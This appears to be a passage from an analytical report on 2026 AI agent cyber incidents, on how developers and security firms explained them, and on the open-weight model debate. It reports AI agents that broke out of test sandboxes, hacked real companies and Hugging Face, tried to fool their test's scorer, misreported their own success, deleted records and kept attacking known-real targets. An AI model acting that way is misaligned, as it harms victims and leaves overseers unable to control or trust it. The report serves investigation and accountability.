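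Dream said it had recovered the agents' entire workspace, which SecureWorld's *Inside the First Confirmed Fully Autonomous AI Cyberattack on a Government* describes as an archive of about 1,400 files. The archive showed that up to eight agents at a time carried out 12 waves of attack over four days in early July. They used two open-source agent programs, Hermes and OpenClaw, mapped 21 connected government systems and gained access to 85 accounts.

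In a statement the next day, Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs confirmed that overseas attackers had targeted government agencies in July with a "hybrid approach" that combined manual work with AI agents such as OpenClaw. Blanchard and Satter's account of the statement doesn't include any of Dream's figures or mention China. Focus Taiwan's *AI agents used in cyberattacks on Taiwan government websites* notes that the ministry did not disclose where the attacks came from.

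Later accounts greatly broadened this limited confirmation. *The Agentic AI threat cluster*, from Tenable, another security company, says the ministry confirmed a "near-autonomous" attack and Dream's numbers. The SecureWorld headline calls the attack "fully autonomous". TechRadar's *World-first autonomous ‘end-to-end’ AI attack against Taiwan tied to Chinese hackers* blames China outright and describes the eight agents as eight AI models. Accounts also differ on what happened to the nuclear safety agency. Blanchard and Satter report that the agents scanned it for weaknesses, while Lagonsin (2026), in *Autonomous AI agents hit Asian government in four-day breach*, says the attackers moved into it.

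Dream and the ministry may not have been describing exactly the same activity. AI Incident Database's *Hermes agent* places the intrusion on 1–4 July, but Taiwan's alerts began on 20 July. Officials may have taken that long to notice. The database also lists a report from a different firm, Hunt.io, that an unidentified intruder had left Hermes running unattended inside the network of Thailand's finance ministry in July. That report makes Dream's general account more plausible but doesn't confirm its figures.

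The figures are also weak because Dream reconstructed the campaign from files the agents had produced, and agents can misreport their own success, as Claude and OpenAI's agents had already done. Taiwan could check its own login records to see how many of the 85 accounts the attackers actually accessed.

Dream had a commercial interest in the story. In June, Dream (2026) had announced $260 million in new funding at a valuation of $3 billion. Three weeks after its report on the attack, it was promoting its platform as the world's "most powerful cyber defence AI", according to The National's *Dream says its platform has been ranked most powerful cyber defence AI* (2026). This interest is a good reason to ask for the archive, but not to assume that Dream made it up. The evidence supports an overseas attack on Taiwan's government in which AI agents did part of the work. Dream's evidence for the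 number of records is unconfirmed, and the ministry's description conflicts with calling the attack "fully autonomous".

### Which objections survived 2026

Anthropic's espionage report came out shortly after the MIT paper collapsed and eight days after Google's report. Beaumont had been right about the MIT paper, so many people would naturally have trusted his judgement again. But Anthropic had watched its own model being used, while the ransomware researchers could not show how they had identified AI in other people's attacks.

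A poor record among earlier claims should affect how sceptically a reader starts. It should not decide where the reader ends up. Suppose that only one dramatic claim in four holds up, so the odds on a new one start at 1 to 3. Then the firm produces evidence, perhaps logs that match a victim's, which is nine times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. Multiplying the starting odds by nine gives:

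$$\frac{1}{3} \times 9 = 3$$

The odds are now 3 to 1 in favour of the claim, so someone who dismissed it because of the earlier failures would probably be wrong. In an outbreak, defenders who made that mistake could lose the first few days, when there would be the fewest copies to remove.

Some doubts about Anthropic's report concerned what agents were capable of. *Security researchers question whether coding agents allow unprecedented automated attacks* records the view, common among independent experts in late 2025, that agents could not yet perform multi-step tasks without human input. The Hugging Face intrusion later showed that they could. Some people dismissed OpenAI's disclosure of the intrusion as publicity, but the victim's own records confirm it. The experts' main reason for disbelieving Anthropic was therefore a poor guide to what agents would soon do. The intrusion still does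 not prove that Anthropic described the 2025 campaign accurately, because models had improved a great deal in between.

Anthropic was too cautious when it called Claude's invented results an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face even though they had misunderstood how their test was scored.

Cris Thomas of the security company Semgrep said of the Taiwan attack that "there's still a human in there somewhere", because somebody had to choose the target and set the objective. People still do both in most deliberate hacking. Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government* reports that more than 1,000 prompts led to more than 5,000 commands in the Mexican government breach, or roughly five commands per prompt. The Silent Lynx operator sent orders to an agent by phone but let it run some potentially destructive commands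 without approval. But at Hugging Face, no person chose the target, so finding a person somewhere in the chain of events in an outbreak would not show that anyone was still in control.

Sancho's point about fragility holds only for malware that depends on a closed model or a hosted service. Guan and colleagues' worm carried its own model, so there was no outside account for a developer to close.

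Beaumont's observation that the techniques were familiar has held up better. OpenAI's agents used stolen credentials, and the worm spread through weaknesses common in corporate networks. So Gee's advice to fix the basics, including passwords and the handling of stolen login sessions, is still sound. But it is less reassuring than it seemed in 2025, because agents let one person try familiar techniques against many more targets.

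The demand for technical indicators is still as valid as before, because it concerns the quality of the evidence, not the abilities of AI. Because Dream refused to share its data, outsiders had much the same difficulty checking its claims as they had with Anthropic's report. A firm that discovers an outbreak may be unable to publish everything without exposing victims or helping imitators. But it could still publish file fingerprints and give the full archive to a government cyber agency or a competing firm, which could check the central claims and say which ones the evidence supports.

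## Reading a frontier developer's account

A *frontier developer*, a company that trains the most capable models, might have caused the outbreak it is describing and might hold the only records that prove it. A security firm's conflict of interest is different, since it may sell more software by overstating an outbreak. In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google each had to explain break-ins by their own agents, so there is now a fair amount of evidence about what developers say in this position and how well their statements hold up over time.

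### What each explanation would cost

If agents running on a developer's model began to spread, the company could describe the event in several ways, and it might have reason to attribute the outbreak to someone else's model.

| Description | Liability and regulation | Investors | Reputation for capability | Reputation for safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A customer misused the model | Much of the blame moves to the customer, but regulators may ask why the safeguards failed | May see a normal cost of having many customers | Rises a little | Falls if the misuse was easy |
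| A contractor or faulty test let the agents out | The contractor may share the bill, though the developer had to supervise it | May see a problem that engineers can fix | Changes little | The company looks careless, but its products look sound |
| A rival's open-weight model did it | New rules would fall mainly on the rival | May expect customers to switch | Changes little | Rises by comparison |
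| The developer's own model was misaligned | Victims may sue, and regulators may restrict the model | May fear delays and a flaw in every product | Rises, because the model did something difficult unaided | Falls furthest |

The law on such cases is unsettled. In Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, Marcus Hutchins pointed out that it matters whether somebody *knowingly* hacked a website, which gives a developer a legal reason to stress that it never intended the attack. Lack of intent may not be enough to protect the developer. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that 15 Republican state attorneys general told OpenAI it may have broken the law in the Hugging Face breach, and Alabama's attorney general later sent a subpoena, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*.

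A developer that boasts about a model's capability also risks triggering its own safety commitments. OpenAI's safety framework commits it to halt development of a model with "critical" hacking ability until it has adequate safeguards. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, a column by the technology journalist Casey Newton, notes that the Hugging Face attack seemed to meet the definition of "critical". OpenAI did not answer when Newton asked whether the attack met it.

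If a developer's own model caused the damage, blaming a faulty test is usually the explanation that least harms the developer's reputation. The developer admits a mistake that engineers can correct and implies that customers are using a sound product.

### What research on blame predicts

In *The Politics of Blame Avoidance* (1986), the political scientist Kent Weaver argued that politicians care more about escaping blame than winning credit, because voters react more strongly to losses than to gains. Politicians therefore keep damaging matters off the agenda, push difficult decisions onto others and look for scapegoats. Christopher Hood, in *The Blame Game* (2011), added that organisations protect themselves by shaping how people see a harm, handing risky work to others and following procedures that are easy to defend.

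Timothy Coombs, who studies corporate crises, argues that the public blames a company least when it looks like a victim, more when the crisis looks like an accident, and most when the company could have prevented it. He advises companies to match their response to the blame: they can play down their part in an accident, but they should apologise and make amends for harm they could have prevented.

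Applied to AI developers, this research suggests four predictions:

- A developer will begin with the least blameworthy account that the known facts allow.
- If a contractor was involved, the developer will give it a prominent part.
- The developer will admit more as outsiders gain access to its records.
- A developer that expects nobody else to reveal an incident will keep quiet.

### How the accounts of 2026 held up

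| Developer and incident | First public explanation | Part given to Irregular, an outside tester | Time from learning of it to publishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Hugging Face | Models with reduced safeguards were fixated on solving a test | None | 1 day |
| Anthropic, three organisations | Mainly an operational failure | Shared a misunderstanding with Anthropic | About a week |
| OpenAI, one website | A misconfigured test | Ran the test | 6 days |
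| Meta, one company | A misconfigured test | Caused the misconfiguration | – |
| Google, three companies | The model did no harm and stopped by itself | Ran the test | About 7 weeks |

On 21 July OpenAI called the Hugging Face intrusion an "unprecedented cyber incident" and explained that the models had "reduced cyber refusals for evaluation purposes". It acknowledged that it needed to strengthen its models' alignment but did not call their actions misaligned.

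On 26 August, OpenAI wrote in a blog post, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), that the agents' actions "were misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks" and called the incident a "warning shot". Its technical report, published the same day, was more guarded, describing "misaligned behavior in an outlier scenario".

The two August documents also differ by one important word. OpenAI conceded in the technical report that early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", but wrote "should have" in the blog post. The blog post's wording comes close to an admission of fault, which would be more useful to a victim's lawyer than a concession that somebody had a chance to act.

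OpenAI's own evidence counts against the word "outlier", because most of the circumstances were not unusual, though their combination may have been. OpenAI found that its agents had increasingly probed and exploited their surroundings during one of the training runs behind the main model, and that training had sometimes rewarded them for it. Impossible-looking tasks were not rare either, since no OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. Those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board.

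Anthropic had to revise its account further. In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July after reviewing about 141,000 test runs, Anthropic judged the break-ins "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". (A harness is the software that connects a model to its tools.) Anthropic had told Claude that it had no internet access, so Claude treated real systems as part of a simulation. Anthropic noted that its newest model had stopped once it identified its target as real. It also distinguished Claude, which had used a connection that somebody had left open, from OpenAI's models, which had broken out through an unknown flaw.

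In September Anthropic withdrew much of that explanation. While gathering transcripts for METR, it had found a batch that its first search missed, including a fourth incident from January. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. It now called Claude's actions misaligned and described the models as reckless and biased towards evidence that let them carry on. It regretted making strong claims about what Claude believed from what Claude had written.

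Anthropic changed its mind largely because it reran the models from points partway through the incidents. When researchers gave Mythos 5 clearer signs that it was on the real internet, it kept attacking until the evidence was unambiguous. In July, Anthropic had found it encouraging that the newest model decided to stop, but this may have been luck, because the model continued in most reruns. Anthropic also disclosed that Opus 4.7 had deleted records at one company, a detail missing from the July post.

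The basic facts Anthropic gave in July mostly held up, with additions, but its explanation did not. Anthropic attributes the error partly to its wish to disclose quickly, which is a fair excuse and a good reason to treat any developer's first explanation as provisional. Corrections may also reach the public slowly. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reported on the September assessment but still said that the model had "believed" the false description of its environment.

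### The contractor that four developers shared

All four of Anthropic's incidents happened during tests built by Irregular, a company that tests AI models' hacking skills. The test machines should have had no internet access, but they did. On 4 August OpenAI (2026) disclosed that one of its models had broken into a real website during an Irregular test because the site had the same name as the fictional target. OpenAI called this a misconfiguration and thanked Irregular for its partnership.

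Meta blamed Irregular more directly. The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) reports that Meta said "a misconfiguration by Irregular" had given its model internet access. Irregular replied that this was the same fault Anthropic had already disclosed and that it involved no sophisticated hacking. WUWM (2026) adds that Meta would not say more about what its model had done, and that it released its statement on the day Mark Zuckerberg announced a preview of a new coding agent.

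Two days later, US Senator Lisa Blunt Rochester (2026) wrote to Zuckerberg to ask about Meta's own containment and monitoring, and how it approves reduced guardrails. These were the right questions, because a developer that hires a contractor must still check what its model is connected to.

Google learned at the end of July that Gemini had broken into three companies in May, but felt that the break-ins did not require public disclosure, according to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026). It confirmed them on 18 September, after The Wall Street Journal had approached it. Sabin (2026) notes in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* that Google was by then one of the few AI labs that had not disclosed a security lapse.

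*20 posts tagged “accidental-cyberattacks”* (Willison, 2026) quotes the Journal's report of Google's reasons, which were that Gemini had done no harm and had stopped each time as soon as it determined that the company was real. It had guessed passwords in one case and used credentials from a public repository in the other two. *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* (Kerns, 2026) reports that it retrieved no information. Even if all of this is accurate, Google should rerun Gemini from the points where it stopped before anyone is reassured by its restraint. Anthropic drew a similar conclusion about its own newest model and then had to qualify it.

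Irregular's mistake explains how models from four developers reached the internet, but not why Opus 4.7 kept attacking a company it had recognised as real while Gemini reportedly stopped. The mistake also does not clear the developers. It affected a test as early as January, and none of them is known to have noticed before Anthropic searched its logs in late July. Anthropic acknowledged that either side could have caught the problem by checking the connections or monitoring the logs, and said it would approach the fixes as if it alone were responsible.

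The predictions were therefore fairly accurate. Meta shifted responsibility to others, Google kept quiet, and OpenAI and Anthropic both started with gentler descriptions than they ended with. Anthropic's readiness to share the blame with Irregular fits the predictions less well. A theory of blame avoidance also does not easily explain why OpenAI drew so much attention to how capable its agents had been.

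### Whether OpenAI's disclosure was publicity

Hutchins told Straight Arrow that OpenAI's July statement was "a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second". Heather Ceylan, head of information security at the software company Box, thought it made both OpenAI and Hugging Face look too good. Like Higgins, the media researcher Johannes Klingebiel objected that talk of AI "going rogue" excuses the company.

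The statement gives these critics some support. OpenAI referred to "state-of-the-art cyber capabilities" and announced that Hugging Face had joined its trusted access programme, which lets defenders use OpenAI's models for security work. It encouraged others to apply, and ended the statement with a friendly quotation from Hugging Face's chief executive.

Hutchins thought the real story was OpenAI's recklessness in reducing the guardrails, running the models in a poorly sealed environment and failing to watch them closely. He did not suggest that OpenAI had invented the attack, but some social media users called the whole affair a marketing stunt. Newton, who discloses having a fiancé at Anthropic, dismissed that idea in Platformer as "ridiculous", pointing out that OpenAI had lost control of its models, they had hacked one of its partners, it had not noticed for days, and law enforcement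 had become involved. Newton took more seriously the suggestion that OpenAI might gain by presenting a security failure as proof of capability, but doubted that the gain could outweigh the risk of a model nobody can control.

OpenAI's next actions are better evidence than the tone of its statement. It paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, moved staff to security and alignment, and in late August still had its largest planned training run on hold. A company would rarely accept that much delay for publicity. However, outsiders could not observe the pause in training, so the evidence for it is OpenAI's word. They could see that OpenAI had postponed the release of its next model, Astra, but OpenAI said it did so because hackers might use Astra to overwhelm human defenders, an explanation that also promotes the model's abilities to some extent.

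Newton was right that the attack was a real and expensive failure, and Hutchins was right about how OpenAI presented it. Officials can accept a developer's admission that its agents attacked someone while being as skeptical of its descriptions of the agents' skill as they would be of any vendor's claims about its product.

Klingebiel's objection also affects how much to trust a developer's admission of misalignment. Such an admission damages the developer's reputation for safety, which is a reason to believe it. But it can also draw attention away from the people who were supposed to be watching the model. OpenAI's admissions that its own staff missed warnings in May and June deserve the most trust, because they benefited the company least.

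### How to check a developer's account

Comparing the account with the questions outsiders have already asked is a good way to find what it left out. *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Forlini, 2026) reports that within days of the July statement, Ryan Greenblatt, the Redwood Research scientist who later helped to investigate, had posted a 13-point list of areas to explore. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who has left the company, requested a detailed transcript and asked whether the top-level agent had known about the hacking. According to Fortune (2026), a week after the statement Hugging Face published a 23-page report on the attack, while OpenAI added seven bullet points.

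Forlini (2026) points out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI's August report answered many of the questions but omitted the prompt the company had given the agents. METR's report did describe the instructions. Neither report mentioned that OpenAI's agents had attacked RubyGems, a public library of software packages, in May. Willison notes that outside researchers revealed that attack in September.

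True statements can also leave a false impression. In July OpenAI wrote that its security team had "discovered this anomalous activity internally". The team did follow up an internal alert, but on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face had publicly announced the intrusion.

When OpenAI knew about the agents' behavior depends on whose knowledge counts as the company's. OpenAI says that in late May an internal team saw an agent using the message board and saw forbidden internet access. It also says that in early July the significance of the messages was not apparent to the leaders responsible for responding to incidents. Both statements can be true, so an investigator should ask which people knew, whom they told and what those people did about it.

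**Who set the scope?** Forlini reports that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. That week includes the attack on Hugging Face but excludes the agents' first messages in May, the decision in June to let the test continue, and the attack on OpenAI's own systems on 19 July. The independent investigators could therefore judge the agents' conduct much better than the staff's, and the public has to rely mainly on OpenAI for information about the missed warnings. The terms also excluded how the agents' conduct arose in training.

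METR nevertheless defended the arrangement. It thanked OpenAI for access to staff and transcripts, and said that this set "an excellent precedent". METR has a reason to be polite, because it needs developers' cooperation for future investigations, but the access was useful. In July OpenAI had said that the agents broke into Hugging Face to get the test's solutions. METR used the transcripts to show that most of them were trying to fool the scorer. Its access was too narrow to establish whether OpenAI should have stopped the agents sooner.

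Anthropic later agreed to broader terms. According to Anthropic, METR may read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and talk to employees, who may share confidential information. The agreement runs for eight weeks, compared with six days at OpenAI's offices, and the two sides can extend it.

**Who could redact?** Some redactions are reasonable. Anthropic at first held back most of its transcripts to protect the organisations that Claude had attacked. A reader should check whether anyone independent has seen the full version, and whether the developer could delete passages from the independent report before publication. Any such power should appear in the terms of the engagement. OpenAI said METR and Redwood would publish the terms of theirs.

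OpenAI repeatedly cited the security company CrowdStrike as an outside adviser that had helped to validate its findings, but it also lists CrowdStrike among the experts "retained to assist counsel". American companies often hire investigators through their lawyers because this can keep the investigators' work confidential in a lawsuit. CrowdStrike may well have improved OpenAI's report, but its involvement is weak public evidence for the findings unless it publishes what it found.

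### What to expect in an outbreak

If an outbreak ran on a developer's own closed model, the developer's first statement would probably be right about which model was involved but too favorable to the developer about the cause. OpenAI took 36 days to call its agents' conduct misaligned, and Anthropic took more than a month. Officials could not wait that long while the agents kept copying themselves. They should act on the developer's facts at once, order it to preserve everything, and ask on the first day for the agents' instructions, the raw transcripts and the names of any staff who had noticed something odd. A developer that blames a customer will normally have that customer's prompts, which should show whether anybody told the agents to spread.

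No developer had to explain an outbreak of agents running on stolen weights in 2026, so what follows is inference. Theft would make the developer look like a victim, the position on Coombs's scale that carries the least blame. But a company could say "stolen" whether a spy had copied the files or its own agents had copied themselves out. To tell these apart, investigators would need the access logs for the storage that held the weights, and evidence of whether a person or an agent controlled the account that copied them. Outsiders could not match a captured copy to a closed model by themselves, because the developer does not publish the weights. The developer would have to let a government agency compare them, and its claim of theft would deserve little belief if it refused.

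A developer would gain the most from blaming a rival's open-weight model, especially if it was already lobbying for restrictions on such models, but it would also have the least evidence to offer. Its technical analysis could still be useful if others could check it. But closed models can install open ones, as Claude and GPT did with Qwen in Air and colleagues' tests. Before blaming the model found on infected machines, a developer should search its own logs for an agent that might have put it there. It should also publish how it searched, because a search can miss incidents, as Anthropic's first search of its own logs did.

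## Weighing the charge that open-weight models are to blame

A developer that blamed a rival's open-weight model for an outbreak would have plenty of company. Some officials and safety campaigners already distrust such models and would make the same charge with no product to protect. In full, the charge has four premises:

1. The agents ran on an open-weight model.
2. A closed model would have refused the work, or its developer would have noticed the agents or cut them off.
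3. Publishing the model was therefore a decisive cause of the outbreak.
4. Restricting publication would prevent a repeat.

A critic can be right that the agents ran on a published model and wrong about everything that is supposed to follow from it.

### Which model did what

Identifying the model weights on infected machines would show what the copies ran on but not which model broke in first, since a closed model can install an open one. Investigators should find out which model broke into the first few machines and whether the copies later switched models. Files on the first machine or a closed-model developer's logs from the hours before the first infection might show this. If a closed model did the difficult part, its developer shares the blame.

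The captured copy may also differ from the published model. If someone trained it further on hacking material, investigators should try the same attack with the original. If the original fails, whoever did the extra training would bear part of the responsibility. The publisher would still share it, because outsiders can rarely alter a closed model so freely.

### What a closed model would have stopped

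The guardrails on an open-weight model can be weak even before anyone tampers with them. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the safeguards on Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, did not stop it from trying to write attack code or break into a simulated network.

Closed models refuse more often, but a launcher can ask again. GPT-5.4 refused in 56% of Air and colleagues' replication runs. If every attempt had that chance of refusal, independently of the others, the chance of five refusals in a row would be only 6%:

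$$0.56^5 \approx 0.06$$

A model that has refused a request will probably refuse the same wording again, so real attempts aren't independent. But a launcher can reword the request or split it into harmless-looking tasks, as the spies who used Claude Code did. Refusals may help most by giving the developer a chance to notice the attempts.

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both went a week or more without noticing break-ins by their own agents. But both were running their own tests at the time, and they may watch paying customers more closely.

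Platformer points out that developers of closed models can suspend an attacker's account or report it to the police. This is the best argument for closed models, but suspension would come too late if the agents had already installed an open model elsewhere.

In a real outbreak, investigators could test this premise by giving the launcher's original prompt to the closed models on sale at the time, with their public safeguards switched on. They could also ask each developer how long it took to suspend accounts for similar conduct.

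### Why the known breakouts came from closed models

Defenders of open weights can point out that the agents that broke out of tests and hacked real companies in 2026 ran on closed models. But in August, researchers disclosed that Kimi K3 had also escaped a UK test environment, through a configuration flaw, according to OECD's *Chinese AI Model Kimi K3 Escapes UK Cybersecurity Sandbox* (2026). Semafor's *Chinese AI model breaks through constraints* (2026) notes that K3 did not try to hack anything once it was out, but that it had no need to because the answers to its test were freely available online.

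The recorded incidents show that keeping weights private is not enough to keep agents contained. They are much weaker evidence about which kind of model would power an outbreak. Closed-model developers have the most capable models, run hacking tests with guardrails off and can search millions of transcripts afterwards. Nobody can search the transcripts of every private copy of Qwen, so similar incidents on open-weight models could easily go unreported.

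### How much the release added

In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues argue that critics should measure *marginal risk*, the risk a release adds beyond that already posed by closed models and older tools. They ask critics to identify a specific threat, describe the existing risk and defences, show how the release changes them, and consider how easily society could defend itself. They conclude that research at the time was too limited to establish the marginal risk of several kinds of misuse, including hacking.

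For an outbreak, the marginal risk is a difference between two probabilities:

$$\Delta = P(\text{outbreak} \mid \text{release}) - P(\text{outbreak} \mid \text{no release})$$

Suppose the chance of an outbreak in a given year is 4% with the release of an open-weight model and 3% without it. The release adds one percentage point, so if an outbreak then happens, the chance that it would not have happened without the release is about one in four. Calling the release "decisive" would probably be wrong. If the chance of an outbreak without the release were only 0.5%, that one in four would become seven in eight, and critics would have a strong case. These numbers are invented, and nobody has good estimates of the real ones.

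How much blame an open-weight release deserves also depends on what else the launcher could have downloaded. If the agents ran on Kimi K3, Moonshot could say that the launcher would otherwise have used GLM-5.2, an earlier open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Z.ai could say the same about Qwen. Each developer might be right that its own release added little, even though an outbreak would have been far harder if none of them had published. This marginal-risk argument can protect one developer from blame without justifying the general practice of publishing capable models. Investigators should repeat the attack with the next-best open-weight model available on the day of the launch, and separately estimate what the launcher could have done without any open-weight model.

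Advocates can also argue that open-weight models lag behind. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that recent ones performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. ExploitBench, a test of whether a model can turn known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks, shows how quickly a developer can close part of the gap. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* gives the following results, which Z.ai reported in August 2026:

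| Model | Type | ExploitBench score |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Open-weight | 24.4% |
| Kimi K3 | Open-weight | 32.2% |
| GLM-5.3 | Open-weight | 54.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Closed | 76.5% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Closed | 78.0% |

UK AISI and CAISI got almost the same scores for GLM-5.2 and K3. They found that K3 achieved the most serious result, running code of the attacker's choice, in none of 41 tasks, while the most capable closed models achieved it in 20 on average. The testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards, so the comparison overstates what customers could get those models to do.

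An outbreak would not require such difficult attacks, so a model can be months behind the best and still be good enough to spread. In the same assessment, K3 completed a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network in one of ten attempts, while the best closed models succeeded in six or seven. The network had deliberate weaknesses and no active defenders, but many real machines are also badly protected, and the Toronto team's worm spread through weaknesses of that kind using an open-weight model.

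### Whether the launcher takes all the blame

Moonshot or Z.ai could reply that it gave millions of people a general tool, that nearly all of them used it lawfully, and that only the launcher chose to release agents onto other people's machines. Courts often treat someone else's deliberate act as breaking the link between an earlier mistake and the harm. That is a strong reason to hold the launcher mainly responsible.

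But a developer would share the blame with the launcher if it had good reason to expect that someone would use its model this way. The charge of *reckless* release therefore depends on what the developer knew before it released the model. UK AISI and CAISI published their findings about K3's safeguards on 23 July, and Moonshot released the weights within days. A critic would say Moonshot ignored a warning, while Moonshot could answer that the same assessment placed K3 well below the best closed models. Investigators should ask for the developer's own test results, any warnings it received and what it changed in response.

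### What GLM-5.2 did at Hugging Face

Advocates of open weights often argue that defenders need models they can run themselves, and their favourite example is Hugging Face's response to the July intrusion. When its staff tried to analyse the attackers' logs with leading closed models, the providers' guardrails blocked the requests. The logs were full of real attack commands, and the guardrails could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, running on its own machines. The company says the analysis took hours instead of days, and neither the attackers' data nor the stolen credentials left its systems.

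The story became more dramatic as others retold it. *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026) ran under a headline about using the model "to battle" a cyberattack. A week later the chipmaker Nvidia wrote that Hugging Face had used GLM-5.2 to analyse the logs "and contain the intrusion". Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, shared posts crediting the model with a "heroic stand".

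*Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident*, by Scott Alexander of the blog Astral Codex Ten, objects that the Chinese model GLM-5.2 did not stop the attack. OpenAI's agents achieved their goal and left, and GLM-5.2 read the logs afterwards and failed to identify the culprit. Alexander also points out that Hugging Face's business benefits when open models look good. He thinks OpenAI had a reason to like the story too, because a heroic defence sounds less alarming than an attack that succeeded completely.

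Alexander is right about the order of events. Hugging Face used a language model to help detect the intrusion, but it did not say that this was GLM-5.2 or credit GLM-5.2 with removing the attackers. Still, Alexander somewhat understates GLM-5.2's contribution. Its analysis showed which credentials the attackers had touched and separated real damage from decoys, which a victim has to know before it can clean up properly. The criticism that it failed to identify the culprit is also weak, since no outsider could have recognised OpenAI's unreleased prototype.

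Hugging Face drew a more modest conclusion than its admirers. It advised defenders to have a capable model ready on their own machines before an incident, but wrote that its experience was not an argument against safety measures on hosted models. Developers could prevent some of the refusals through schemes like OpenAI's trusted access programme, though SANS, a cybersecurity training organisation, notes that almost everyone is outside such programmes. In an outbreak, thousands of victims might apply at once, and many would not want to send stolen passwords to another company even if accepted.

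So defenders have a good reason to want open-weight models. But Hugging Face needed a model that would read attack code, which takes less capability than inventing new attacks. Its experience is a strong argument against removing every capable open-weight model and a much weaker one for publishing each new model as soon as it is finished.

### Who took which side

The July intrusion happened during an argument in Washington about Chinese models. Nvidia's letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) urged policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions on open models". Twenty-five companies and organisations, including Microsoft, Meta, Hugging Face and IBM, signed it on 24 July, and OpenAI and Google signed over the weekend. ComplexDiscovery counted 77 signers by 28 July, still not including Anthropic or Amazon.

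The signers conceded that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", that released weights are "beyond the original developer's control", and that altered versions are hard to trace or reverse. But they argued that defenders need models about as capable as those attackers use, and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure.

On 27 July Nvidia launched the Open Secure AI Alliance, which promises to share open tools for protecting software and agents. Nvidia's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance* lists more than 120 partners, including Amazon, Microsoft and Hugging Face, but not OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta. Nvidia urged policymakers to treat open models as "defensive assets, not liabilities". Platformer saw the alliance mainly as a lobbying effort. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) observes that a company's business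 model helps predict its position. Nvidia sells more chips when there are more models to run, while OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to models that only they control.

The same day, Anthropic published a statement by its chief executive, Dario Amodei, who wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models and called those without dangerous capabilities a public good. He thought the more capable ones might be riskier than closed models because guardrails are hard to apply, use is hard to monitor and nobody can withdraw the weights. He wanted mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He also disputed the letter's assumption that wide access helps defenders more than attackers, and said tests should settle the question.

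The Decoder, citing The New York Times, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic lobbied for restrictions on Chinese rivals on national security grounds. This is compatible with Amodei's denial, because restrictions can fall short of a ban. Amodei openly favoured limits on chip sales to China and action against large-scale *distillation*, which means training a model on another model's output.

OpenAI's position is less clear. It signed the letter, and in Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) its spokesperson said that Chinese advances "are not an argument against openness". Yet in August its president, Greg Brockman, warned that open-weight models with hacking skills near the best available would "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". The letter does not mention China, so a signer could want American models published and Chinese ones restricted without contradicting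 it. But a model's nationality has little to do with the risk of an outbreak, because a launcher could use an American open-weight model just as well.

### Moonshot's attempt at a middle course

A developer could also publish a model after removing some of its dangerous skills. Moonshot tried this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, a further-trained version of K3 that it announced in October 2026. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) explains that the model's hacking ability had risen as a side effect of training on broad coding data and tasks. Moonshot removed security-related material from two stages of training but kept the general coding tasks.

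It then compared the result with a version trained on everything. Each model received a program's source code, a short hint and the finished software, and had three attempts to exploit a recently disclosed flaw and run code of its choice. The targets included the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports the scores:

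| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the removal | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model | 85.7% |

The removal doubled the model's failure rate on the tasks, from 9.5% to 19%. But it reversed only about a sixth of the improvement since K3, and the released model could still solve four tasks in five. Moonshot deserves credit for publishing a comparison that shows how modest the effect was.

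The removal would probably do even less to prevent an outbreak. An agent that breaks in with a stolen password needs no new exploit, and renting a server or installing a model takes ordinary computing skills, which Moonshot did not want to remove. Somebody with the weights could also retrain the model on security material. Investigators could measure how much the removal mattered by running both versions through a complete replication test like the one by Air and colleagues, which would cover the steps that an exploit test leaves out.

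Moonshot justified the release on the grounds that K3.1 Pro was still less capable than closed models that had been public for at least three months. This is a marginal-risk argument, but it leaves out the developer's power to cut off a closed model. Two models with the same capability score may pose quite different risks of an outbreak if only one can run on a captured machine.

Z.ai instead planned to hold back GLM-5.3's weights for about two weeks after launch while vetted security partners tested the model. A delay gives defenders time to prepare and, unlike removing training data, leaves them with the full model afterwards, but two weeks is too short to fix much.

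### What restrictions could prevent

A ban could not recall copies that people had already downloaded, so the models behind an outbreak would still be available for the next one. Bans on American companies using Chinese models would be particularly poorly targeted because, as Amodei points out, the people who misuse such models are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses.

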